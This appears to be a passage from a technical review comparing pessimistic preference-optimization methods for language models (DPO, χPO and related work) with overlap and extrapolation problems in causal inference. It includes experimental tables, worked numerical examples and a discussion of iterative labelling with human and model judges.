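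The popular remedy of adding a supervised loss to DPO, which trains the model to imitate responses in the data, does not help in this construction. When the data contain neither rare response, the imitation loss is the same for both reward functions. Guarantees for this remedy require that any average of two candidate reward functions is also a candidate, a condition that neural networks do not satisfy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that adding such a loss improved on plain DPO, so it can still be useful in practice.

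### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on about 93,000 TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with reference summaries on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates and standard errors over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
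| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

With one pass at $\beta=0.05$, a standard setting for DPO, the two methods are about equal, but χPO tolerates poor settings much better. In this experiment, χPO would therefore mainly help developers who cannot tune DPO carefully, by avoiding a collapse. χPO also deteriorates after four passes at $\beta=0.05$, so it reduces overoptimization without eliminating it.

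The experiment does not directly test the theorem's formula. Because large ratios made training unstable, Huang and colleagues used the link function $z^\alpha+\gamma\log z$. They searched over $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for χPO but did not give DPO the same additional tuning. The settings they list appear to correspond to $\alpha=1/4$ in five of the six rows, which penalises large ratios more than KL but less than chi-squared. By the same argument as before, the largest ratio is then $(1+R/\beta)^4$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.005$, this is about 1.6 billion instead of 201. They state that such intermediate penalties also have single-policy guarantees, with a slower rate.

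### Other tests and rival methods

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived the chi-squared penalty in a different way. They assume that a learned or hand-written reward correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and ask how far a new policy can move from that policy before the correlation becomes useless. Their answer does not involve the number of comparisons.

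The main idea fits in a few lines. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The learned reward is then $\rho$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence in its usual form. Hence

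$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\text{learned gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

At a divergence of 1, if the correlation is 0.9, the learned reward must rise by 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. If the correlation is 0.5, it must rise by 0.87. A less accurate reward therefore needs a stronger penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the chi-squared and KL penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in preference fine-tuning of a language model with reinforcement learning. The chi-squared penalty often led to a higher true reward. Its results also tended to be less sensitive to the penalty strength, as χPO's were on TL;DR.

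*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* keeps DPO's logarithm and tries to make DPO's KL penalty work properly. Near the start of training, DPO's loss contains a term in the squared difference of log ratios. This term acts like a KL penalty while the compared responses resemble what the current policy writes, but less so as the policy moves away from them. In an example with four responses, the gradients of the squared term and the KL penalty pointed in similar directions when $\beta$ was large but could point in opposing directions when $\beta$ was small.

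Multiplying each pair's loss by the product of its two ratios corrects this in expectation, and the method clips the product to limit its variance. The reweighting reduces overoptimization, especially when $\beta$ is small. But it restores only a KL penalty, and it cannot weight responses missing from the data.

Other methods are pessimistic about the labels instead of coverage. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that labellers' disagreement and inconsistency persist however many comparisons developers collect. For each pair, their method, DPO-PRO, trains on the least favourable preference probability within $\sqrt{s\,q(1-q)}$ of an estimate $q$, where $s$ sets the amount of caution. With $q=0.7$ and $s=0.1$, a model that already favours the first response trains as if labellers preferred it only 56% of the time. If each pair has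 a single yes-or-no label, the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

On UltraFeedback with accurate labels, GPT-4o mini preferred DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 43.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for DPO-PRO at $s=0.1$. When labels were flipped with probability 0.6, the figures were 27.0% and 28.0%. At that rate the labels are wrong more often than right, so a method that learns less from them has an obvious advantage. In a public-health task, DPO-PRO lowered the win rate from 55.0% to 35.3% when labels were accurate, but raised it from 45.0% to 63.9% when 30% were flipped. DPO-PRO guards against unreliable labels but not against poor coverage of responses in the comparisons. *SquareχPO* (2025) addresses both problems by adapting χPO to corrupted labels and to labels with noise added for privacy.

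### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem for χPO requires that the model can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty. The three-response case from Gopalan and colleagues violates this condition because its one-parameter model could not represent the true reward. The data in that case covered all three responses equally under the reference policy, so a coverage penalty would not address the cause of the failure.

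The theorem also requires the implied rewards of all candidate policies to stay within a known range, which effectively caps every ratio at a multiple of $1/\beta$. Huang and colleagues argue that this assumption is not very restrictive, because the optimal policy satisfies it, but enforcing it for a neural network would mean checking every pair of responses. They also analyse a two-stage version that trains a separate reward model. This version does not need the assumption, because the reward model's scores are easy to clip.

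Labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee when preferences can be circular, even if it only has to choose between two possible descriptions of the labellers. With circular preferences, a policy is good only if no other policy beats it, and checking this requires data on those other policies.

In practice, $\beta$ is hard to choose. The best value depends on the coverage and true reward of the policy that the developers hope to match, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to select it from the data. Jin and colleagues can use cross-validation because they can estimate each candidate's value by weighting held-out patients. For whole responses, those weights are usually too variable. Developers could instead label new responses from each candidate, but then they would no longer be using a fixed dataset.

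### Staying close to a poor reference policy

Pessimism favours what the reference policy already did. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) objects to offline preference optimization in general on the grounds that if a poor policy produced the data, forcing the new policy to resemble it leads to a poor result. A single-policy guarantee does not answer this objection, because it ensures only a result close to the best well-covered policy, which may be mediocre where coverage is bad.

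Pessimism can lead a learner to reject the better treatment, as the penicillin example shows. Suppose patients with an allergy record actually recover 70% of the time on penicillin and 60% on the alternative. With ten such patients on penicillin, the greedy learner correctly recommends it 65% of the time and the pessimistic learner only 38%. Without more data, nobody can tell whether these recovery rates or the original ones are correct. If the hospital follows the pessimistic recommendation, it will give penicillin to even fewer of these patients and learn little more about how they respond to it.

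For language models, the chi-squared penalty may be too strict when it applies to whole responses. If no ratio exceeds $1+R/\beta$, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log(1+R/\beta)$, which is 3 nats for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$. The DPO and HyPO models that Song and colleagues trained at the same $\beta$ reached 27 to 69 nats. A hundred-token response reaches a ratio of 21 when its tokens become 3% more likely on average. Such a change might just add a greeting or shorten the sentences, without making the reward uncertain. The penalty treats every change in wording alike, even when the comparisons already show which style labellers prefer. This could be one reason why the weaker link function worked better in the experiment, though Huang and colleagues attribute their choice to numerical stability.

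### Penalties that shrink and penalties that stay

Pessimism changes the target only if the penalty persists as data accumulate. For a fixed policy, the penalty of Jin and colleagues shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. With unlimited data it disappears, leaving the original problem of finding the policy with the best outcomes. The penalty therefore affects the estimate but not the target. The same is true of χPO in theory, where the recommended $\beta$ also shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

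A fixed $\beta$ changes the objective. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a response 1% of the time, and that response's reward is 1 point higher. With $\beta=0.1$, χPO's optimum gives it 8.7% of the time, no matter how many comparisons show that it is better. If $\beta$ fell to 0.01 as the data grew a hundredfold, the optimum would give it 93% of the time.

Current practice looks more like the fixed version. Huang and colleagues hold $\beta$ at 0.05 or 0.005 and do not vary the amount of data. As Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training, but they do so to keep the divergence near a chosen value, not to account for the number of comparisons.

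A fixed penalty could be defended in two ways. One is to treat it as part of the goal, as *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) does by taking the penalised value as the learning objective for a family of divergences. The other follows from Laidlaw and colleagues' argument. If the reward model can never represent the true reward, its correlation with the true reward stays below 1 even with unlimited comparisons, and removing the penalty entirely would be unsafe. Developers would then need to set $\beta$ from the reward model's measured accuracy. For errors that do shrink with more data, the theory implies dividing $\beta$ by ten when the number of comparisons rises from 10,000 to a million.

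## Extrapolation, bounds and new comparisons

A pessimistic learner avoids responses that the comparisons cover poorly, even if they are good. To find out how good these responses are, developers can extrapolate from well-covered responses, calculate the best and worst values consistent with the data, or collect new comparisons. Medical researchers have the same options when overlap fails. All three options keep the original target, but the first two require assumptions about cases that nobody has observed.

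### Why overlap gets worse with more characteristics

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that overlap becomes implausible as a study records more about each patient. Analysts want to record many characteristics to reduce the chance of missing one that influences both treatment and outcome. But the more they know about a patient, the better they can predict the treatment, and overlap fails where that prediction is nearly certain.

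In a hypothetical population, half the people take a treatment. Each of many yes-or-no characteristics is present in 55% of treated people and 45% of untreated people, and the characteristics are independent within each group.

| Characteristics recorded | Accuracy of the best prediction of treatment | People with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
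| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

Each characteristic predicts treatment only weakly, but together they predict it well. In the last row, trimming at 0.1 would keep only 0.2% of people. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of people left after trimming is at most the error rate of the best prediction of treatment divided by the cut-off, which here gives a limit of about 0.7%.

They also prove a general result. Suppose half of the population is treated and all propensities lie between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. The chi-squared divergence between the treated and untreated groups is then at most $\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean of any quantity differs between the groups by at most its standard deviation times the square root of that divergence. For $p$ independent characteristics with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference in means is therefore at most

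$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, this is 0.27 for 100 characteristics and 0.027 for 10,000. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies, because the two groups must be nearly balanced on average.

The requirement is weaker if a few underlying factors make the characteristics strongly correlated. Overlap can also hold if treatment depends on only a few of the characteristics. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that remove information about who gets treated but keep everything needed to control confounding.

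The same mathematics applies to text, although this is an inference. In an equal mix of responses from the new and reference policies, the "treatment" is that a response came from the new policy. If the probability of treatment given the text always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the KL divergence between the policies is at most 1.76 nats, however long the responses are. For 100-token responses, that is less than 0.02 nats per token. The summarisers that Song and colleagues trained far exceeded the 1.76-nat limit, at 27 to 69 nats. Overlap between whole responses is therefore unrealistic, and any method that keeps the original target has to assume something about how responses resemble each other.

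### Extending a trend to uncovered cases

Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018), in *Estimating Population Average Causal Effects in the Presence of Non-Overlap*, argue that trimming and overlap weights are unsuitable when policymakers need the effect on a whole population. They studied whether natural gas compressor stations, which keep gas moving through pipelines, increase deaths from thyroid cancer and leukaemia. Their data covered 978 counties in the central United States, 291 of which had a station. Their method has four steps:

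1. Estimate each county's propensity to have a station. A propensity counts as covered if more than ten counties of each kind have similar ones. In these data, 12% of counties were not covered.
2. Estimate the effect in each covered county with a model that adds up many small decision trees.
3. Fit a smooth curve to these effects and extend it to the uncovered counties. Decision trees cannot do this well, because their predictions stay flat beyond the data.
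4. Increase the variance of each extrapolated effect in proportion to its distance from the covered region.

The table gives the estimated effects on the change in mortality rates between 1980 and 2014, with 95% intervals.

| Cause of death | All counties, with extrapolation | Covered counties only |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid cancer | 0.99 (−0.31 to 2.24) | 1.09 (0.13 to 2.04) |
| Leukaemia | 0.91 (−0.36 to 2.21) | 0.99 (0.01 to 1.96) |

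The two methods give similar estimates, but only the trimmed ones are statistically significant. The trimmed results apply to a more urban set of counties and are sensitive to how Nethery and colleagues defined the covered region. The other method's wider intervals more accurately describe what these data show about the whole population.

The method works only if the trend continues. In simulations with correct propensities, its 95% intervals contained the true effect almost every time. With a wrong propensity model, the figure was only 35% to 62%, though the tree model alone did far worse. Nethery and colleagues suggest that cautious analysts switch to trimming or weighting when more than 15% of the sample lacks overlap. They also limit the method to practical violations of overlap, because with a structural violation the average effect in the whole population may not be a sensible target.

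A reward model also extrapolates, since it scores any response, even one very different from the labelled responses. An ordinary reward model gives a single score, with no interval that widens as responses become less similar to the labelled ones. Adding such an interval would provide the uncertainty estimate that a pessimistic learner needs.

### Overlap in features instead of texts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize the idea that overlap is needed only for combinations of features. The reward must depend on the texts only through those features (latent sufficiency), and every combination of prompt, first-response and second-response features must have positive probability in the data (latent positivity). If there is also no unmeasured confounding, the chance of preferring one new response to another equals the average preference among labelled pairs with the same features.

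Prompt features matter only when they change what makes a response good, since anything they add equally to the reward of every response cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. For example, the best length is shorter for a summary than for a story, so comparisons of summaries alone cannot show how long a story should be.

In causal inference, D'Amour and colleagues similarly describe studies in which a summary of a patient's characteristics, called a prognostic score, contains everything that predicts the outcome. Overlap then has to hold only for that score. A prognostic score simplifies only the description of the patient, whereas latent features also simplify the treatment, which in this case is the text.

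In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features that determine preferences, so the model has to learn them. It may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness between responses was correlated with the difference in instruction-following.

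The reward models were trained only on the texts and the resulting labels. The first test set had the same correlation as the training data. In every pair in the second test set, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
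| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy in the first column falls by less than 2 points, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly reveal the problem. The second column falls by almost 7 points. When the scores are highly correlated, few training pairs show which feature labellers care about more. If the differences were normally distributed, the features would conflict in 50% of pairs at a correlation of 0 and in 14% at 0.9. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so this level of difficulty is realistic. The problem is a practical violation of overlap, which more data would eventually resolve.

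### When prompts depend on the labeller's objective

Overlap is often worse when people write the prompts they label. People testing a model's helpfulness ask for assistance, while those testing its harmlessness try to provoke bad behaviour. The data then contain few judgments of harmlessness on ordinary requests, or of helpfulness on provocative ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with an extended version of HH, the dialogue dataset with helpful and harmless subsets. In the original data, labellers judged each subset only by its own objective. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the opposite objective, so the study could vary the share of training examples in which prompt type and objective matched, from 50% (no confounding) to 100% (the original data). Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective, and did not include the prompt type.

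The comparison covered three reward models, all built on fixed text representations from Llama 3 8B. The base model received the objective as an additional input. The two-headed model learned a shared representation of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training discouraged representations that made this prediction easy. The first three accuracy columns are for test examples whose prompt type and objective did not match.

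| Matching examples in training | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial | Adversarial, matching test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

With complete confounding, every model's accuracy on mismatched examples is below 55%, not far above the 50% of random guessing. The more elaborate models do slightly worse on these examples than the base model, so their architectures did not make up for the missing combinations. When 10% of the training examples (about 3,000 comparisons) are mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched examples rises by 5.4 points. An even split raises it by another 4.8 points but lowers accuracy on matching examples by 2.1 points.

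Confounding probably does not explain the whole gap between matching and mismatched examples, since a gap of 2.6 points remains at 50%. The synthetic labels might account for some of the gap. The models also received each labeller's objective, which real datasets rarely record. The text representations stayed fixed, so a fully fine-tuned reward model might generalise differently.

### Same comparisons, opposite results

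In the simulation by Song and colleagues with 16 features per response, DPO raised the probability of the best response even though no comparison included that response. A smaller, made-up example shows how this happens and when it would fail.

The reference policy gives short, medium and long responses equally often. All the comparisons are between short and medium responses, and labellers prefer medium by a reward difference of 1. The model can only add the same amount of reward for each step up in length, so it gives long responses a reward 1 higher than medium ones. With $\beta=1$ and unlimited comparisons, DPO's probabilities for short, medium and long responses become 9%, 24% and 67%.

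| True rewards (short, medium, long) | Average reward before DPO | Average reward after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

In the first row, DPO shifts probability toward the best response, even though that response is not in the data. The probability of the preferred response in the data falls from 33% to 24%, which is a good sign here. In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so neither the loss nor a held-out set of similar comparisons could distinguish them.

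One comparison between a medium and a long response would give some evidence, and a few dozen would usually settle the question. Without them, the developers can either assume the trend holds or work out how much their conclusion depends on that assumption.

### Calculating best and worst cases

Bounds replace a single prediction with the range of values that the data and a stated assumption permit. Change the penicillin example so that doctors never gave penicillin to the 200 patients with an allergy record. Among the other 800, 80% still recover on penicillin, and the recovery rate if everyone took the other antibiotic is still 68%. The average recovery on penicillin is then

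$$0.8\times80\%+0.2\times u,$$

where $u$ is the unknown recovery rate of patients with a record. Since $u$ must lie between 0% and 100%, the ATE lies between −4 and 16 points. A larger study of the same kind would not narrow this range.

An assumption about how similar the two groups are can narrow it.

| Largest assumed difference between the groups' recovery on penicillin | Range for the ATE |
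|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 to 14 points |
| 20 points | 8 to 16 points |
| 30 points | 6 to 16 points |
| 60 points | 0 to 16 points |
| No assumption | −4 to 16 points |

The true effect in this example is 6 points, because patients with a record would recover 50% of the time. The ranges in the first two rows exclude this value, so a narrow range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. The table also shows that penicillin is better on average unless the recovery rate of patients with a record is at least 60 points lower than that of the others, and a doctor may be able to judge whether such a large difference is plausible.

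Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, apply this approach when cases differ in many ways. They assume that the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between cases. If $\hat\mu(x_j)$ is the predicted outcome of a covered case $j$, and $d(x_i,x_j)$ is its distance from an uncovered case $i$, the outcome of case $i$ is at least

$$\max_j\,\big[\hat\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x_i,x_j)\big].$$

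The upper bound adds the distance term and takes the minimum. Khan and colleagues prove that no narrower bounds are possible in large samples under this assumption. The formula needs only the covered cases because uncovered cases do not tighten each other's bounds.

They tested the bounds on data from the Yahoo front page, which recorded whether visitors clicked on a featured article. The simulated logging policy showed only promising articles to visitors who seemed unlikely to click. The new policies would show all the articles to some of those visitors, and between 4% and 17% of the data had no overlap. A prediction model alone overestimated the click rate. With $L=1$, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than those based only on the fact that a click rate lies between 0 and 1.

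$L$ is difficult to choose. We can tell from the observed outcomes that a value is too small, but not that it is large enough, because outcomes may vary more where there are no data. In Khan and colleagues' tests on a yeast protein dataset, the fitted model almost always contradicted $L=1$ with 2,000 observations, and contradicted $L=2$ about nine times out of ten with 10,000. They recommend starting from the decision instead. For example, one of the Yahoo policies is guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% if $L$ is at most 0.5, so decision-makers could ask whether that value is plausible.

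### How irregular would the outcomes have to be?

*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) turns this advice into a check on trimmed estimates. It splits the ATE into the contributions of covered and uncovered patients, estimates the first with an ordinary doubly robust estimator, and bounds the second with a worst-case interval that includes sampling noise. It then increases $L$ until the main finding no longer holds.

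To judge whether that value of $L$ is realistic, they compare it with the covered data. For pairs of covered patients, they divide the difference in predicted outcomes by the distance between the patients. An analyst can then say, for example, that a finding holds unless outcomes vary more sharply among the uncovered patients than in 95% of these pairs.

The paper's main example is a randomised US experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. In a sample of 539 people, the effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.2. The data were then resampled to create poor overlap, with the most extreme propensities given to people with the most extreme estimated effects. This is a hard test for trimming, because the people it drops differ most from the rest. As overlap worsened, the trimmed intervals contained the true effect less and less often. When $L$ was set at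 the 80th percentile of the observed slopes, the worst-case interval for the dropped people contained their true contribution.

The resulting intervals are wide, which Ma, Huang and Namkoong treat as an accurate reflection of how little the data show about uncovered patients. They apply the worst-case method only to those patients because applying it to everyone gave much wider intervals.

Neither of these papers computes bounds for a fine-tuned language model, but the simplest bounds would be easy to calculate. Suppose 70% of a new policy's responses resemble labelled ones and beat the reference policy's 60% of the time, while the other 30% resemble nothing in the data. The overall win rate is then between 42% and 72%, so the data do not show whether training has improved the model. It has improved if the unfamiliar responses win at least 27% of the time.

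Narrower bounds would require a measure of distance between responses. Khan and colleagues warn that most points are far apart in a space with many dimensions, which makes the bounds loose. Numerical representations of text often have thousands of dimensions. Measuring distance on only a few features, such as length and tone, would give shorter distances, but responses that match on both can still differ greatly in quality. Bounds may therefore be most useful for identifying which responses to label next.

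### Labelling what the current policy writes

New data can replace assumptions, and in medicine they usually come from a randomised trial. If 100 of the 200 patients with an allergy record received penicillin, rather than 10, the standard error of their recovery rate on the drug would fall from 16 to 5 percentage points. But the trial would put some of them at risk, and doctors might reasonably refuse to run it. Preference learning has an advantage over most medical studies here, because asking someone to compare two texts is normally much safer and cheaper.

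In each round of iterative preference learning, the current policy generates responses to a set of prompts, labellers compare them, and the developers train the policy again on the old and new comparisons together. Xiong and colleagues analyse a version that pairs the current best policy with a second policy, chosen to explore responses whose relative reward is still uncertain. The new comparisons add information about preferences, whereas HyPO uses new responses only to measure the KL divergence.

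The gain can be large even after one round. In the earlier prompt, where the reference policy gives the better of two responses 1% of the time, only about 198 of 10,000 pairs contain both responses. If the first round of training raises the better response to 60%, then 4,800 of the next 10,000 pairs contain both. Getting that many useful pairs from the reference policy would take about 240,000 comparisons.

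New comparisons can also correct some of the errors that training has amplified. Suppose instead that the two responses are equally good and the developers start with only 1,000 pairs, so the estimated reward difference again has a standard error of 0.45. The table shows what the policy writes next with $\beta=0.1$.

| Error in the rare response's estimated reward | Its probability after the first round | Useful pairs in the next 1,000 |
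|---|---|---|
| 0.45 too high | 47% | about 500 |
| None | 1% | 20 |
| 0.45 too low | 0.01% | 0.2 |

An overestimate of the rare response's quality makes the policy produce it often, so labellers can soon correct the error. After the second round, the standard error is about 0.09, and another overestimate of one standard error would raise the response's probability only to 2.4%. If the response's quality is underestimated, the policy almost stops producing it, and the next 1,000 comparisons will probably not include it. Labelling the current policy's responses is therefore much better at removing bad responses than at rediscovering good ones.

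### Evidence and costs

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports labelling new responses during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found that DPO performed much better on mathematics problems and open-ended instructions when the model generated new responses during training than when it used a fixed dataset. Updating the model that generated the responses only at intervals worked about as well as keeping it always up to date. This is encouraging for human labelling, because people can label a batch of comparisons while the policy stays the same.

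Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to coverage. If each batch is large enough, training moves the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. Under their assumptions, the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But a small first batch can move the policy in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the table above.

It is harder to say how much of the benefit in a typical experiment comes from better coverage. The hybrid data in the WPO experiments, for example, also included responses and scores from a stronger model. A cleaner experiment would use the same labellers and number of comparisons in both conditions, and change only which policy wrote the responses.

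Every round requires new responses and new labels. Generating responses, even without labelling them, made HyPO much slower to train than DPO. Five rounds of 10,000 comparisons require 50,000 judgments, and those for later rounds cannot be collected in advance because the responses do not exist yet.

### Responses that never appear

More rounds of sampling do not help with a response that the current policy never generates. Huang, Jiang and colleagues constructed a case in which training nearly eliminates the best response. New samples in that case would confirm that expected reward has risen but give no sign that the best response has nearly disappeared.

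Mixing in responses from the reference policy limits this problem. In the underrated case above, if one response in each pair came from the reference policy, about 10 of the next 1,000 pairs would be useful instead of 0.2. But this only restores the original coverage. A good response that neither policy produces has to come from elsewhere, such as a human writer, another model or a prompt designed to elicit a different approach.

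Sampling from the current policy also preserves correlations between features. If every answer about work has a formal tone, for example, labelling more of the same answers cannot break that correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature. They also suggest choosing comparisons about which the reward model is uncertain and asking labellers to explain their choices. The HH experiment suggests that even a modest number of comparisons that break a correlation can help.

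### When a model provides the labels

Many developers avoid the cost of human labels by having a reward model or another language model judge the new responses. Song and colleagues note that earlier iterative methods rely on an additional reward model. If that model learned only from the original comparisons, its labels add no new information about human preferences. They are predictions extrapolated from the old data to new responses, and treating them as observations hides this.

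A judge trained on other human data can add information, but its errors do not average out as it labels more comparisons. Suppose people are indifferent between two responses and the judge prefers the first 60% of the time. With more labels, the fitted reward difference converges to $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, instead of zero. With $\beta=0.1$, this difference multiplies the first response's odds by 58, which raises a probability of 1% to 37%. Further rounds of labels from the same judge would not reveal the error.

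Developers could check the judge by asking people to label a random sample of the current policy's responses in each round. If the judge and the labellers disagree, the human labels can correct the judge's average error, much as the weighted residuals in a doubly robust estimator correct an outcome model. The sample has to come from the current policy because training may have made the responses that the judge gets wrong more common. With 400 human comparisons per round, the standard error of a win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points. A sample of this size can detect a 10-point bias in the average but could still miss a serious error on a rare kind of prompt.
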